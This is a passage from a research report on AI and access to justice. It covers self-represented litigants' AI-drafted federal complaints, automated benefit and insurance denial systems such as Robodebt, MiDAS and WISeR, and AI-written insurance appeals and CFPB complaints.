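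Some of the gap may arise because Cohen-Sasson counted only cases that had ended. The flagged share rose throughout the period, so flagged complaints tend to be more recent, and a recent case that has already ended is more likely to have been dismissed quickly. Flagged complaints could therefore look worse even if judges treated flagged and unflagged complaints alike. Following both groups for the same length of time, as Shah and Levy do, would show how much of the gap remains.

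The two studies appear to disagree about quality because they make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of complaints after it. If a fifth of complaints are flagged and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only 1.5 points. The rate Shah and Levy measured rose by about three points, so both studies can be right.

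Neither comparison shows whether AI helped or harmed the people who used it, because that depends on what they would have done without it. Someone whose AI-written complaint fails might otherwise have filed a worse one, hired a lawyer or never sued.

### Newcomers to court, and not especially poor ones

Cohen-Sasson's data suggest that AI is reaching one-time claimants rather than mostly helping a few people who sue constantly. In 79.4% of flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. Some plaintiffs whose names were new to the sample may have sued before in other courts or in other kinds of case.

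It is less clear that AI is reaching the poorest plaintiffs. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who declare they can't afford it. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints had waivers slightly more often than the others (27.3% versus 24.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it.

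Although the share of cases with waivers fell, their number rose by roughly 31%, because the total number of cases by self-represented plaintiffs grew by 55%. The number without waivers rose by about 72%. Access to the courts seems to have improved for poorer people, though less than for everyone else.

### Making an agency act in Vermont

Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, the ability to write a complaint that a court will accept, from access to a remedy. He thinks access to drafting has value even for people who lose, because they still get a hearing. But in some disputes, filing the complaint may be most of what a person has to do to get a remedy.

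Vermont's federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but it received 1,121 in fiscal 2024 and 1,018 in 2025. Nearly all the new cases were lawsuits against the head of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides immigration applications. The plaintiffs wanted the court to make the agency decide their applications, whether or not it approved them. A court order that makes an official perform a duty is called a writ of mandamus. According to Shah and Levy, applicants chose Vermont because its court is small and fast and the rules let them sue there.

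Several of these cases ended without a ruling. In one, the plaintiff sued in April 2024, the government asked the judge to dismiss the case in early July, and the two sides agreed to drop it about two weeks later (PacerMonitor, 2024). Other cases ended in agreed dismissals after two months (PacerMonitor, 2024) and three months (PacerMonitor, 2025). In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont dismissed a similar case because the plaintiff had neither paid the filing fee nor reapplied for a waiver.

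The dockets don't record why the two sides agreed. A plaintiff still waiting for a decision would have had little reason to drop the case, so USCIS may well have acted, but a plaintiff facing a motion to dismiss could also have given up. A handful of dockets also can't show how more than 2,000 cases usually ended.

One applicant's account fits the more hopeful reading. A user on Lawfully, an immigration forum, described preparing a mandamus case with ChatGPT. USCIS approved the application within about a week, and a government lawyer then asked the applicant to drop the lawsuit. The story is unverified, and people whose lawsuits failed are less likely to post about them. But if it is typical, the court's statistics would leave out most of what these plaintiffs achieved, because an agreed dismissal doesn't count as a win.

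It is also unclear how much of the Vermont surge came from chatbots. Shah and Levy describe online groups that shared instructions for using AI to write the complaint. They quote a Reddit guide whose author drafted a case with Microsoft's Copilot and paid a lawyer $150 to check it, but the guide appeared in December 2024, after the busiest year had ended. Lawsuits over immigration delays were also rising before ChatGPT existed. By July 2022, people had filed more than 6,000 of these lawsuits that fiscal year, about three times the annual number two years earlier, according to WFAE's *Record lawsuits challenge immigration application delays* (2022).

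Some applicants had help from businesses. In July 2023, Pro Se Pro launched a service for people waiting for U visas, which are for crime victims who cooperate with the authorities (Pro Se Pro, 2023). It sold step-by-step materials written by immigration lawyers so that applicants could represent themselves in lawsuits over delays. The company later advertised work permits in as little as 39 days for customers who had often waited years.

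The Vermont dockets also contain signs of organized filing. Two plaintiffs with addresses in different states used the same private mailbox number. Three others, including two who sued on the same day (PacerMonitor, 2025), listed the same Delaware office suite as their address. This doesn't show that Pro Se Pro or any other particular company was involved. But when thousands of people have nearly the same complaint, a template that a lawyer has checked can cut the cost of suing as much as a chatbot can, with less risk of error.

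Even if the lawsuits worked, they may have helped some applicants by delaying others. If USCIS has enough staff to decide 100 applications a week and ten applicants sue to be first, ten others have to wait longer. Congress also caps U visas at 10,000 a year, as Vermont Law and Graduate School points out, so a lawsuit can speed up a decision or a work permit but can't create more visas. Applicants as a group gain only if the lawsuits push the agency to hire more people or work faster.

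Leaving out Vermont lowers the self-represented share of federal cases by less than half a percentage point. Nationally, the self-represented share of immigration cases fell after ChatGPT's release, according to Cohen-Sasson.

### People who get sued

The fall in self-represented defendants doesn't mean chatbots failed to help them. Easier drafting can lead a plaintiff to sue, but nobody chooses to become a defendant, so help from chatbots should instead change what defendants do after someone sues them.

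If chatbots help people answer eviction and debt lawsuits in time, fewer of them should lose automatically. Neither study measures that, and federal records would miss most of these lawsuits because state and local courts handle over 90% of civil cases in the US, including most eviction and debt cases.

Shah and Levy expect AI's effect on self-representation to be larger in those courts, which have simpler rules and usually lower fees. That seems likely for the number of filings, but more filings might not favour individuals, because landlords and debt collectors bring many of the cases there and can also use AI to file more. To find out who benefits, researchers would need to compare how many people are sued, how many defendants answer, how many lose by default and how much they pay.

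### The burden on courts and opponents

Every filing, order and scheduled hearing adds an entry to a case's docket, so the number of entries roughly measures how much work the case creates. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. About 87% more cases, each with 38% more entries, would account for that increase. Again, the change was almost all in simple cases, where entries rose from 16.4 to 24.3 per case, while complex cases stayed at about 19.

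Lawyers are writing more as well. In cases where everyone had a lawyer, entries rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which both sides write more without settling more disputes. But so far, self-represented cases take no longer to finish than they did before the pandemic.

Immigration cases are also adding to the courts' workload. Immigrants in detention filed 15,694 petitions for release between August 2025 and February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Rising immigration-related caseload is ‘not sustainable,’ federal judges say*. Most of these came too late to explain the rise in either study, but they will make it harder to isolate AI's effect in newer data.

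Defendants bear part of the burden of the increase in self-represented lawsuits. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more self-represented employment lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024, Bloomberg Government reports. Another firm, Seyfarth Shaw, found a 69% rise in self-represented housing discrimination cases in the first nine months of 2025. A partner at Fisher Phillips said that every litigator in her Denver office had at least one opponent without a lawyer. These firms earn money by defending such cases, and their counts don't show how many of the claims were justified.

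The rise in settlements is also harder to interpret because some defendants may have settled to avoid the cost of a defence rather than because they had wronged the plaintiff. Such settlements still shift bargaining power towards individuals, but they also reward people with bad claims.

Large employers can spread these costs over many cases and use AI themselves. A small landlord or a shop with ten employees may have no more legal expertise than the person suing, and could be worse off than before. Government agencies have lawyers but often can't hire more of them quickly, so Shah and Levy think the agencies could develop a backlog of cases.

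Courts have few ways to expand. Only Congress can add federal judges, and interim guidance from 2024 bars judges from using AI to draft opinions. Judges must read complaints from people without lawyers generously, looking for a valid claim behind technical mistakes, which takes more work than reading a lawyer's complaint. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges (who assist the main federal judges), or creating a new lower court that relies mostly on AI to sort the simplest cases.

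Cohen-Sasson opposes banning litigants from using AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would shut out some people with good claims. He prefers better staff training and procedures for sorting cases early. When sorting, though, a court that has learned to associate AI prose with weak cases might look less carefully at good cases written the same way. Some courts are adding staff. In October 2026, Vermont's federal court advertised for a temporary law clerk to work on self-represented cases.

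## How do institutions use automated decisions against claimants?

Disputes with an insurer or a benefits agency usually start when the institution refuses a payment or demands money back, and the person then has to decide whether to fight. Automation lets an institution issue thousands of these refusals and demands a day.

### How a wrong decision can pay

Institutions often use software to compare two sets of records, such as tax returns and benefit claims, and flag every mismatch. They then refuse the claim or demand repayment without finding out why the records differ, which leaves the person to prove that the claim was valid. Many people never reply because they don't understand the letter, no longer have the documents or don't have the time, and the institution keeps any money they don't contest.

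Suppose an agency sends 10,000 people demands for $1,000 each. One in ten appeals, and everyone else pays. The agency collects $10 million if all the demands are correct and the appeals fail, but it still collects $9 million if all the demands are wrong and every appeal succeeds. Paying staff $50 to check each case first would cost $500,000, and the more mistakes they found, the less the agency would collect.

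Real institutions also care about the law and their reputation, and a court may eventually make them return the money. But in the best-documented government cases, that took years.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry.

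People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had a total for the year. The scheme spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from what people had reported as undeclared income. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The yearly total of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 over the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the student owes nothing.

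Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year often don't have. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

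Recipients had to find old payslips to disprove a debt, and some couldn't respond because of disability or distress. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the file markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

Some people appealed, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government didn't challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where a loss would have been public and harder to ignore. Galanter had described repeat players doing much the same, conceding individual cases to avoid an unfavourable rule.

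The scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists costs of A$971 million for government agencies and A$1.2 billion to settle the debts. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was also linked to several suicides.

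### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide whether people had committed fraud. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In October 2013 it began using the software, called MiDAS, which also searched six years of old claims.

MiDAS checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Claimants had ten days to answer a questionnaire, often sent to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer, the system could record a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, so someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000, including repayment.

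*State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Michigan Public, 2017) reports that Michigan's system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. That rate applies to findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A fuller review, later reported by IEEE Spectrum, found that 85% of about 40,000 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part.

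Michigan state auditors found that many people accused of unemployment fraud couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't properly told them about the accusation (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds, Michigan Building Trades reports. A class action settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, provided another $20 million. The state has acknowledged that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people, but lawyers identified only about 8,100 who qualified for the settlement, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The settlement covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015. The $20 million comes to an average of less than $2,500 per qualifying person, before legal fees.

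### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare and pursued those it suspected of fraud. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications by risk and send the highest-scoring ones to staff to check. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found this use of citizenship discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

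A harsh reading of the law made the damage worse. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill, the tax authority often demanded the whole allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might owe all €10,000. The authority also denied payment plans to many parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

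Appealing didn't help much, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government later recognized many more. It offered each of them at least €30,000.

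These three systems used fixed rules or fairly simple statistics, not language models. The financial incentive is the same with language models, because it depends on cheap decisions and rare appeals, but the mistakes may be different. A language model can read a payslip or a doctor's letter, so it could catch an error like the one in the student's case. But if it makes a different mistake in each case and gives a plausible reason each time, claimants may find it harder to show that they have a common complaint. Averaging was a single flawed method, so one court ruling could invalidate every debt based on it.

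### Cigna and UnitedHealth

American health insurers also use software to refuse claims. Cigna's PxDx compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that aren't on the company's list. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, when at five minutes per claim it would have been 25,000.

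Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said that PxDx didn't deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, though. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients go ahead.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg, says the company stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days, although his doctors thought he needed longer. The family spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year. His estate and other patients allege in a lawsuit that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors. According to STAT, managers at the subsidiary that ran the tool told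 staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed, because the company's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Neither this ruling nor the one against Cigna established that the tools had wrongly denied anyone care.

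A 2024 Senate report found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS disproportionately refused care after hospital stays, according to Truthout. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. This fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't show that software caused the increase.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

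The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth claim that the nH Predict algorithm has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials, so the reversals reveal little about whether the other 998 were correct.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the federal health programme for older people. These insurers often require doctors to get their approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorization. In 2024 they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly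 reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and o the share of appeals that succeed. Let u be the share of the other denials that would have been reversed if someone had appealed, which nobody knows. If everyone appealed, the share reversed would be

a × o + (1 − a) × u

Only the first part is visible, and in 2024 it was 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9% of all denials.

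| Unappealed denials that an appeal would reverse (u) | Share of all denials reversed if everyone appealed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7% | 81% |

Doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, which would make u lower than 80.7%. But some people don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can, and their cases may be just as strong.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. And when an insurer upholds its own decision, it may be repeating a mistake.

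Measuring the error rate requires checking a random sample of all denials. The US health department's inspector general did this for one week of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. If the error rate was still 13% in 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

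Appeal outcomes sometimes reflect the error rate across all cases. In Michigan, only 8% of the agency's fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and the state's initial review of both appealed and unappealed cases found nearly the same error rate. Without that review, nobody could have known that the appealed cases were typical.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, large insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of the refusals that were appealed. The corresponding figures were 14% and 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 18% and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.7% for Medicare Advantage, because the newer analysis covers fewer insurers and uses a different method.

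Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse more of their decisions because any refusal they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two markets don't have automatic outside review. This difference suggests that institutions correct more mistakes when they expect outside review, although the markets also differ in other ways.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Doctors in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, have rarely needed advance approval for treatments. In January 2026 the government began a six-year pilot of advance approval, called WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review doctors' requests with the help of AI. A doctor can treat the patient without requesting approval, but the company then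 reviews the bill before Medicare pays, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and low quality scores reduce their pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, the companies would lose payment on fewer than 2% of refusals.

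Medicare's AI review program was chaotic at first. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters from Medicare officials to four of the six companies. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. Another had sent no decision letters at all. The University of Washington's hospitals said approvals that used to take one to three days now took 15 to 20, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Two of the companies said they had mostly fixed their problems, which they blamed on technical faults or a rushed start.

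The best evidence on WISeR's effects compares the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states received steroid injections 15% less often than expected and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

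*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in the use of treatments that officials had planned to include in the program but didn't. This makes it more likely that the new prior authorization rules caused the decline in the use of the treatments they covered. The data also include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

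The drop was smaller in the second three months, perhaps because doctors had learned how to get requests approved. The researchers couldn't tell whether patients had missed useful care or avoided wasteful care.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal it, but the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026.

### The case for automation

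Claims need checking because doctors in traditional Medicare earn more when they provide more services. Prior authorization can cut waste without obvious harm. When Medicare required it for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, the requirement saved about $650 million over four years, and officials extended it nationwide after concluding that it maintained access and quality. That programme didn't depend on AI, so it is stronger evidence for checking claims in advance than for automating the checks.

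Speed is the best-supported benefit of automation. In 2025 the median response to a standard request took about one day in all three insurance markets, although the legal limit was two weeks. KFF thinks technology probably explains part of this. But an insurer that approves most requests instantly will have a low median even if the difficult ones wait much longer.

Software can also be more consistent than people. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company where the prices two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55%. A claimant's result shouldn't depend on who reads the file. However, consistency is only valuable if the rule is right, and Robodebt consistently applied a faulty rule.

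The case for fraud control depends heavily on the programme. The Government Accountability Office estimates that fraud cost US unemployment insurance $100 billion to $135 billion during the pandemic, and no agency could have checked every claim by hand. The Robodebt inquiry heard that fraud in Australia's welfare system was tiny, according to an extract from its report in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate system flags mostly innocent people. If 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 900 guilty people and 4,950 innocent ones.

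An institution can get much of the speed of automation with less of the risk by letting software approve claims but not refuse them. In WISeR, for example, the company in Ohio told officials that its software wouldn't be ready in time and that it would approve every request until it was. Approving everything would defeat the purpose of a permanent programme, but automatically approving clear cases would leave staff more time for the others.

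### When human review works

The most common safeguard is a rule that a person must review every refusal, and WISeR has one. In Texas, the companies approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore reversed about 22 of every 38 initial refusals, so they weren't just approving whatever the software recommended, although the figures cover one state for a short period.

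In Michigan, fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often as automatic ones. That is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and the difference may partly reflect the kinds of cases staff handled.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch officials who checked high-risk applications couldn't see why the model had flagged them, only that the applicant was supposedly suspicious. Cigna's doctors had a reason for each rejection but apparently spent almost no time checking it. The trial with Los Angeles caseworkers showed that even people who know the subject well often accept a wrong suggestion.

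Human review seems to help when the reviewer has enough time, sees the evidence and can disagree without penalty. A law that requires only a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee any of these. A random audit of refusals, with published results, would test whether reviewers are really checking.

### Reasons and legal limits

People also need to know why an institution refused them. A doctor can send a missing scan if the letter mentions it, but a patient told only that the treatment isn't necessary has to guess what to prove. Medicare officials complained that the WISeR company in Washington had sent blank or incomplete decision letters. Clear explanations should make AI tools that write appeals more useful, though they do little for someone who can't get the missing evidence.

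Several states have restricted insurers' use of AI to deny care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary, based on the patient's own circumstances. Later that year, Texas went further and barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such decisions, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

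These laws have large gaps. States generally can't regulate employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most workers with insurance through their jobs, and federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. It is also hard to test whether the laws work, because federal rules don't require insurers to report how many refusals involved AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to do so.

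Some states try to reduce the number of decisions instead. Massachusetts has banned prior authorization for many services, including some that insurers nearly always approved. WISeR exempts doctors for a year if at least 80% of their requests have succeeded, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). The exemption spares patients of established doctors a delay, but a doctor with few requests may struggle to build a record.

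The EU's AI Act will set broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Authorities will have to provide effective human oversight, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for benefits systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

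EU data protection law limits decisions made entirely by machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore may not be able to avoid the limits by having an official approve whatever the software recommends.

The AI Act would probably cover a model like the Dutch one. For health insurance, though, its high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme that used Robodebt's averaging might not count as AI.

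## Can AI-written complaints and appeals restore the balance?

Most disputes with an insurer, a bank or a council never reach a court. A patient can appeal to the insurer, a borrower can complain to a regulator, and a tenant can ask a tribunal to review the rent, usually for little or nothing. Much of the work in these disputes is writing, so AI assistants should help more here than in a lawsuit. But better letters shift power only if they lead institutions to pay more of what they owe.

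### Services that write insurance appeals

Several American services now write appeals for patients whose insurer has refused to pay. Counterforce Health does it for free. A patient uploads the refusal letter, the insurance policy and any supporting documents, such as a doctor's letter, and gets back a draft to send to the insurer, according to GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). Asking for these documents at the start avoids a problem with general chatbots, which often answer without the relevant facts.

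Claimable charges about $50 and sends the appeal itself. To stop its software from inventing sources, the company restricts it to a curated set of medical studies, insurance law, past appeals and clinical policies. The drawback is that Claimable covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

Holden Karau, a software engineer, built Fight Health Insurance after years of disputes over her own care and her dog's, as Weissmann (2024) recounts in *Fight Health Insurance*. Patients use the tool for free, while clinics, health systems and drugmakers pay for a professional version, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports. Drugmakers gain when insurers pay for their drugs, so patients have a wealthy ally, at least when they want an expensive drug.

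### What the success rates show

After its pilot, Claimable announced that it had an 80% success rate and had recovered nearly $3 million for patients. In February 2026 its co-founder, Warris Bokhari, still put the rate at 80% and the total at more than $30 million, according to TIME (2026). In WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, he puts the success rate at 75%.

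Counterforce's reported success rates vary more. In May 2025 it reported that just over 50% of its appeals succeeded, compared with 40% of appeals in general. CareYaya, a company whose chief executive also chairs Counterforce, later cited a rate of around 70% for a single rheumatology clinic, but its *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health* gives 70% as the rate across thousands of refusals. Fight Health Insurance's success rate was still unclear in December 2024, after more than 1,000 people had used it (Best of AI's *Tech engineer's side project helps people appeal healthcare denials* (2024)).

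These figures all come from the services or people close to them, and none compares users with similar patients who wrote their own appeals. That comparison matters because many appeals succeed without AI. A success rate of 80% would be ordinary in Medicare Advantage, where insurers reverse most of the refusals people appeal, but impressive in the federal insurance marketplace, where they reverse fewer than half.

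Claimable's patients may also have unusually strong cases, since the company chooses which treatments it handles appeals for. If they would have won 70% of the time with a letter from their doctor, Claimable's 80% success rate is an improvement of ten percentage points. Comparing that rate with a general average of 40% would make the improvement look like 40 points.

Claimable may win partly because of who receives its letters. It sends some appeals to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the insurer, according to Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). This probably works best while few patients do it, since an executive who might step in after one such letter is unlikely to read a thousand.

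In an independent study, *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write requests for insurers to approve kidney drugs in 29 scenarios, then judged whether the letters were correct and well reasoned. The study didn't measure whether an insurer would have paid. A service with more requests than it can handle could test this by choosing at random whom to help first, then comparing how many of those patients get their treatment covered with how many of those still waiting do.

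The services are still small, even if they work very well. At an average of $1,000 per appeal, $30 million would represent 30,000 successful appeals. Insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024 alone (KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*).

### Do AI-written complaints win more often?

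Better evidence comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards them to banks, lenders and credit bureaus and publishes the companies' responses. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) studied 1.13 million complaints from March 2015 to March 2024, and counted a complaint as AI-written only if an AI detector rated it at least 99% likely to be. The AI-written share was close to zero before ChatGPT and reached 9.8% by March 2024.

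After ChatGPT's release, companies offered some relief in 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those almost certainly written by people. But people who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that affect how companies respond.

To deal with this, Shin and colleagues used how many households in each complainant's zip code had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use. If internet access and home language affect companies' decisions only through AI use, they can help separate the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it. With this method, they estimated AI's effect at 6.9 percentage points (plausible range 4.9 to 8.9).

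That assumption is hard to verify because neighbourhoods differ in many other ways. Shin and colleagues found that neither fact about the zip code predicted relief for complaints filed before ChatGPT. This supports the assumption, but some other difference between the neighbourhoods could have started to matter after 2022.

The same analysis suggests that people who used AI would have been less likely than average to get relief without it. If so, AI is helping people who are worse at presenting a case, much as it helped weaker workers in the customer support and writing studies.

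Relief usually isn't money, though. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) classified companies' past responses to CFPB complaints and found that 2.6% involved money, 31.8% some other action, and the rest no action. A gain of 6.9 points in relief therefore doesn't mean that another 6.9% of complainants got paid, although a corrected credit report can be worth a lot to someone applying for a mortgage.

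### Better writing or better facts?

An assistant could help by adding facts or by presenting the same facts better. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of presentation in three online experiments with 1,010 people. ChatGPT edited real complaints without changing the facts, and participants rated from one to seven how likely they would be to offer compensation.

In the first experiment, edited complaints scored about 0.31 points higher than the originals. The effect was almost the same (0.32) among people who had worked in finance. It fell to 0.17 in the third experiment, where the edited and original complaints were the same length. Length may therefore explain part of the earlier effect, although the third experiment also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity. Participants weren't spending their own or an employer's money, so these results are better evidence that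 presentation matters than of the size of its effect.

If a clearer letter wins more money on the same facts, companies have been underpaying people with sound claims because their letters were unclear. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. They also suggest building AI help into the complaint form, which would reach people who don't have an assistant or don't think to use one.

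### Who uses AI to complain

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that AI had written or heavily edited 17.7% of the text by August 2024. Shin and colleagues' figure is lower partly because they counted only complaints that were almost certainly AI-written.

AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees (19.9%) than in areas where more did (17.4%), whereas surveys of AI use in general find that it rises with education. The difference also held when Liang and colleagues looked only at highly urban areas (21.4% versus 17.8%), so urbanization alone doesn't explain it. Shin and colleagues found that early use was highest where more residents spoke another language at home, though use had evened out across areas by 2024.

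These are averages for areas, so the people using AI in a less educated area could be its most educated residents. The figures also leave out everyone who never complained. Still, they suggest that complaints may be one use of AI that reaches people with less education.

Rural areas lagged well behind, at 10.9% compared with 18.2% in highly urban ones. In early 2023 the two had been about level.

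### If everyone writes a good complaint

In these data, AI had little effect on the total number of people who got relief. If 9.8% of complaints use AI and each is 6.9 percentage points more likely to succeed, the overall success rate rises by only about 0.7 points. Even that assumes AI users' gains don't come at the expense of people who complain without AI.

The benefit could also fade as more people use AI and clear writing no longer sets a complaint apart, much as happened with tailored proposals on Freelancer.com. Shin and colleagues' data end in March 2024 and don't show how handlers' views of AI-written complaints have changed.

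Companies could also have AI read the complaints. To test how this might work, Priest had AI models rewrite CFPB complaints in 36 styles meant to reflect differences in age, education, social class and location. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other action or nothing.

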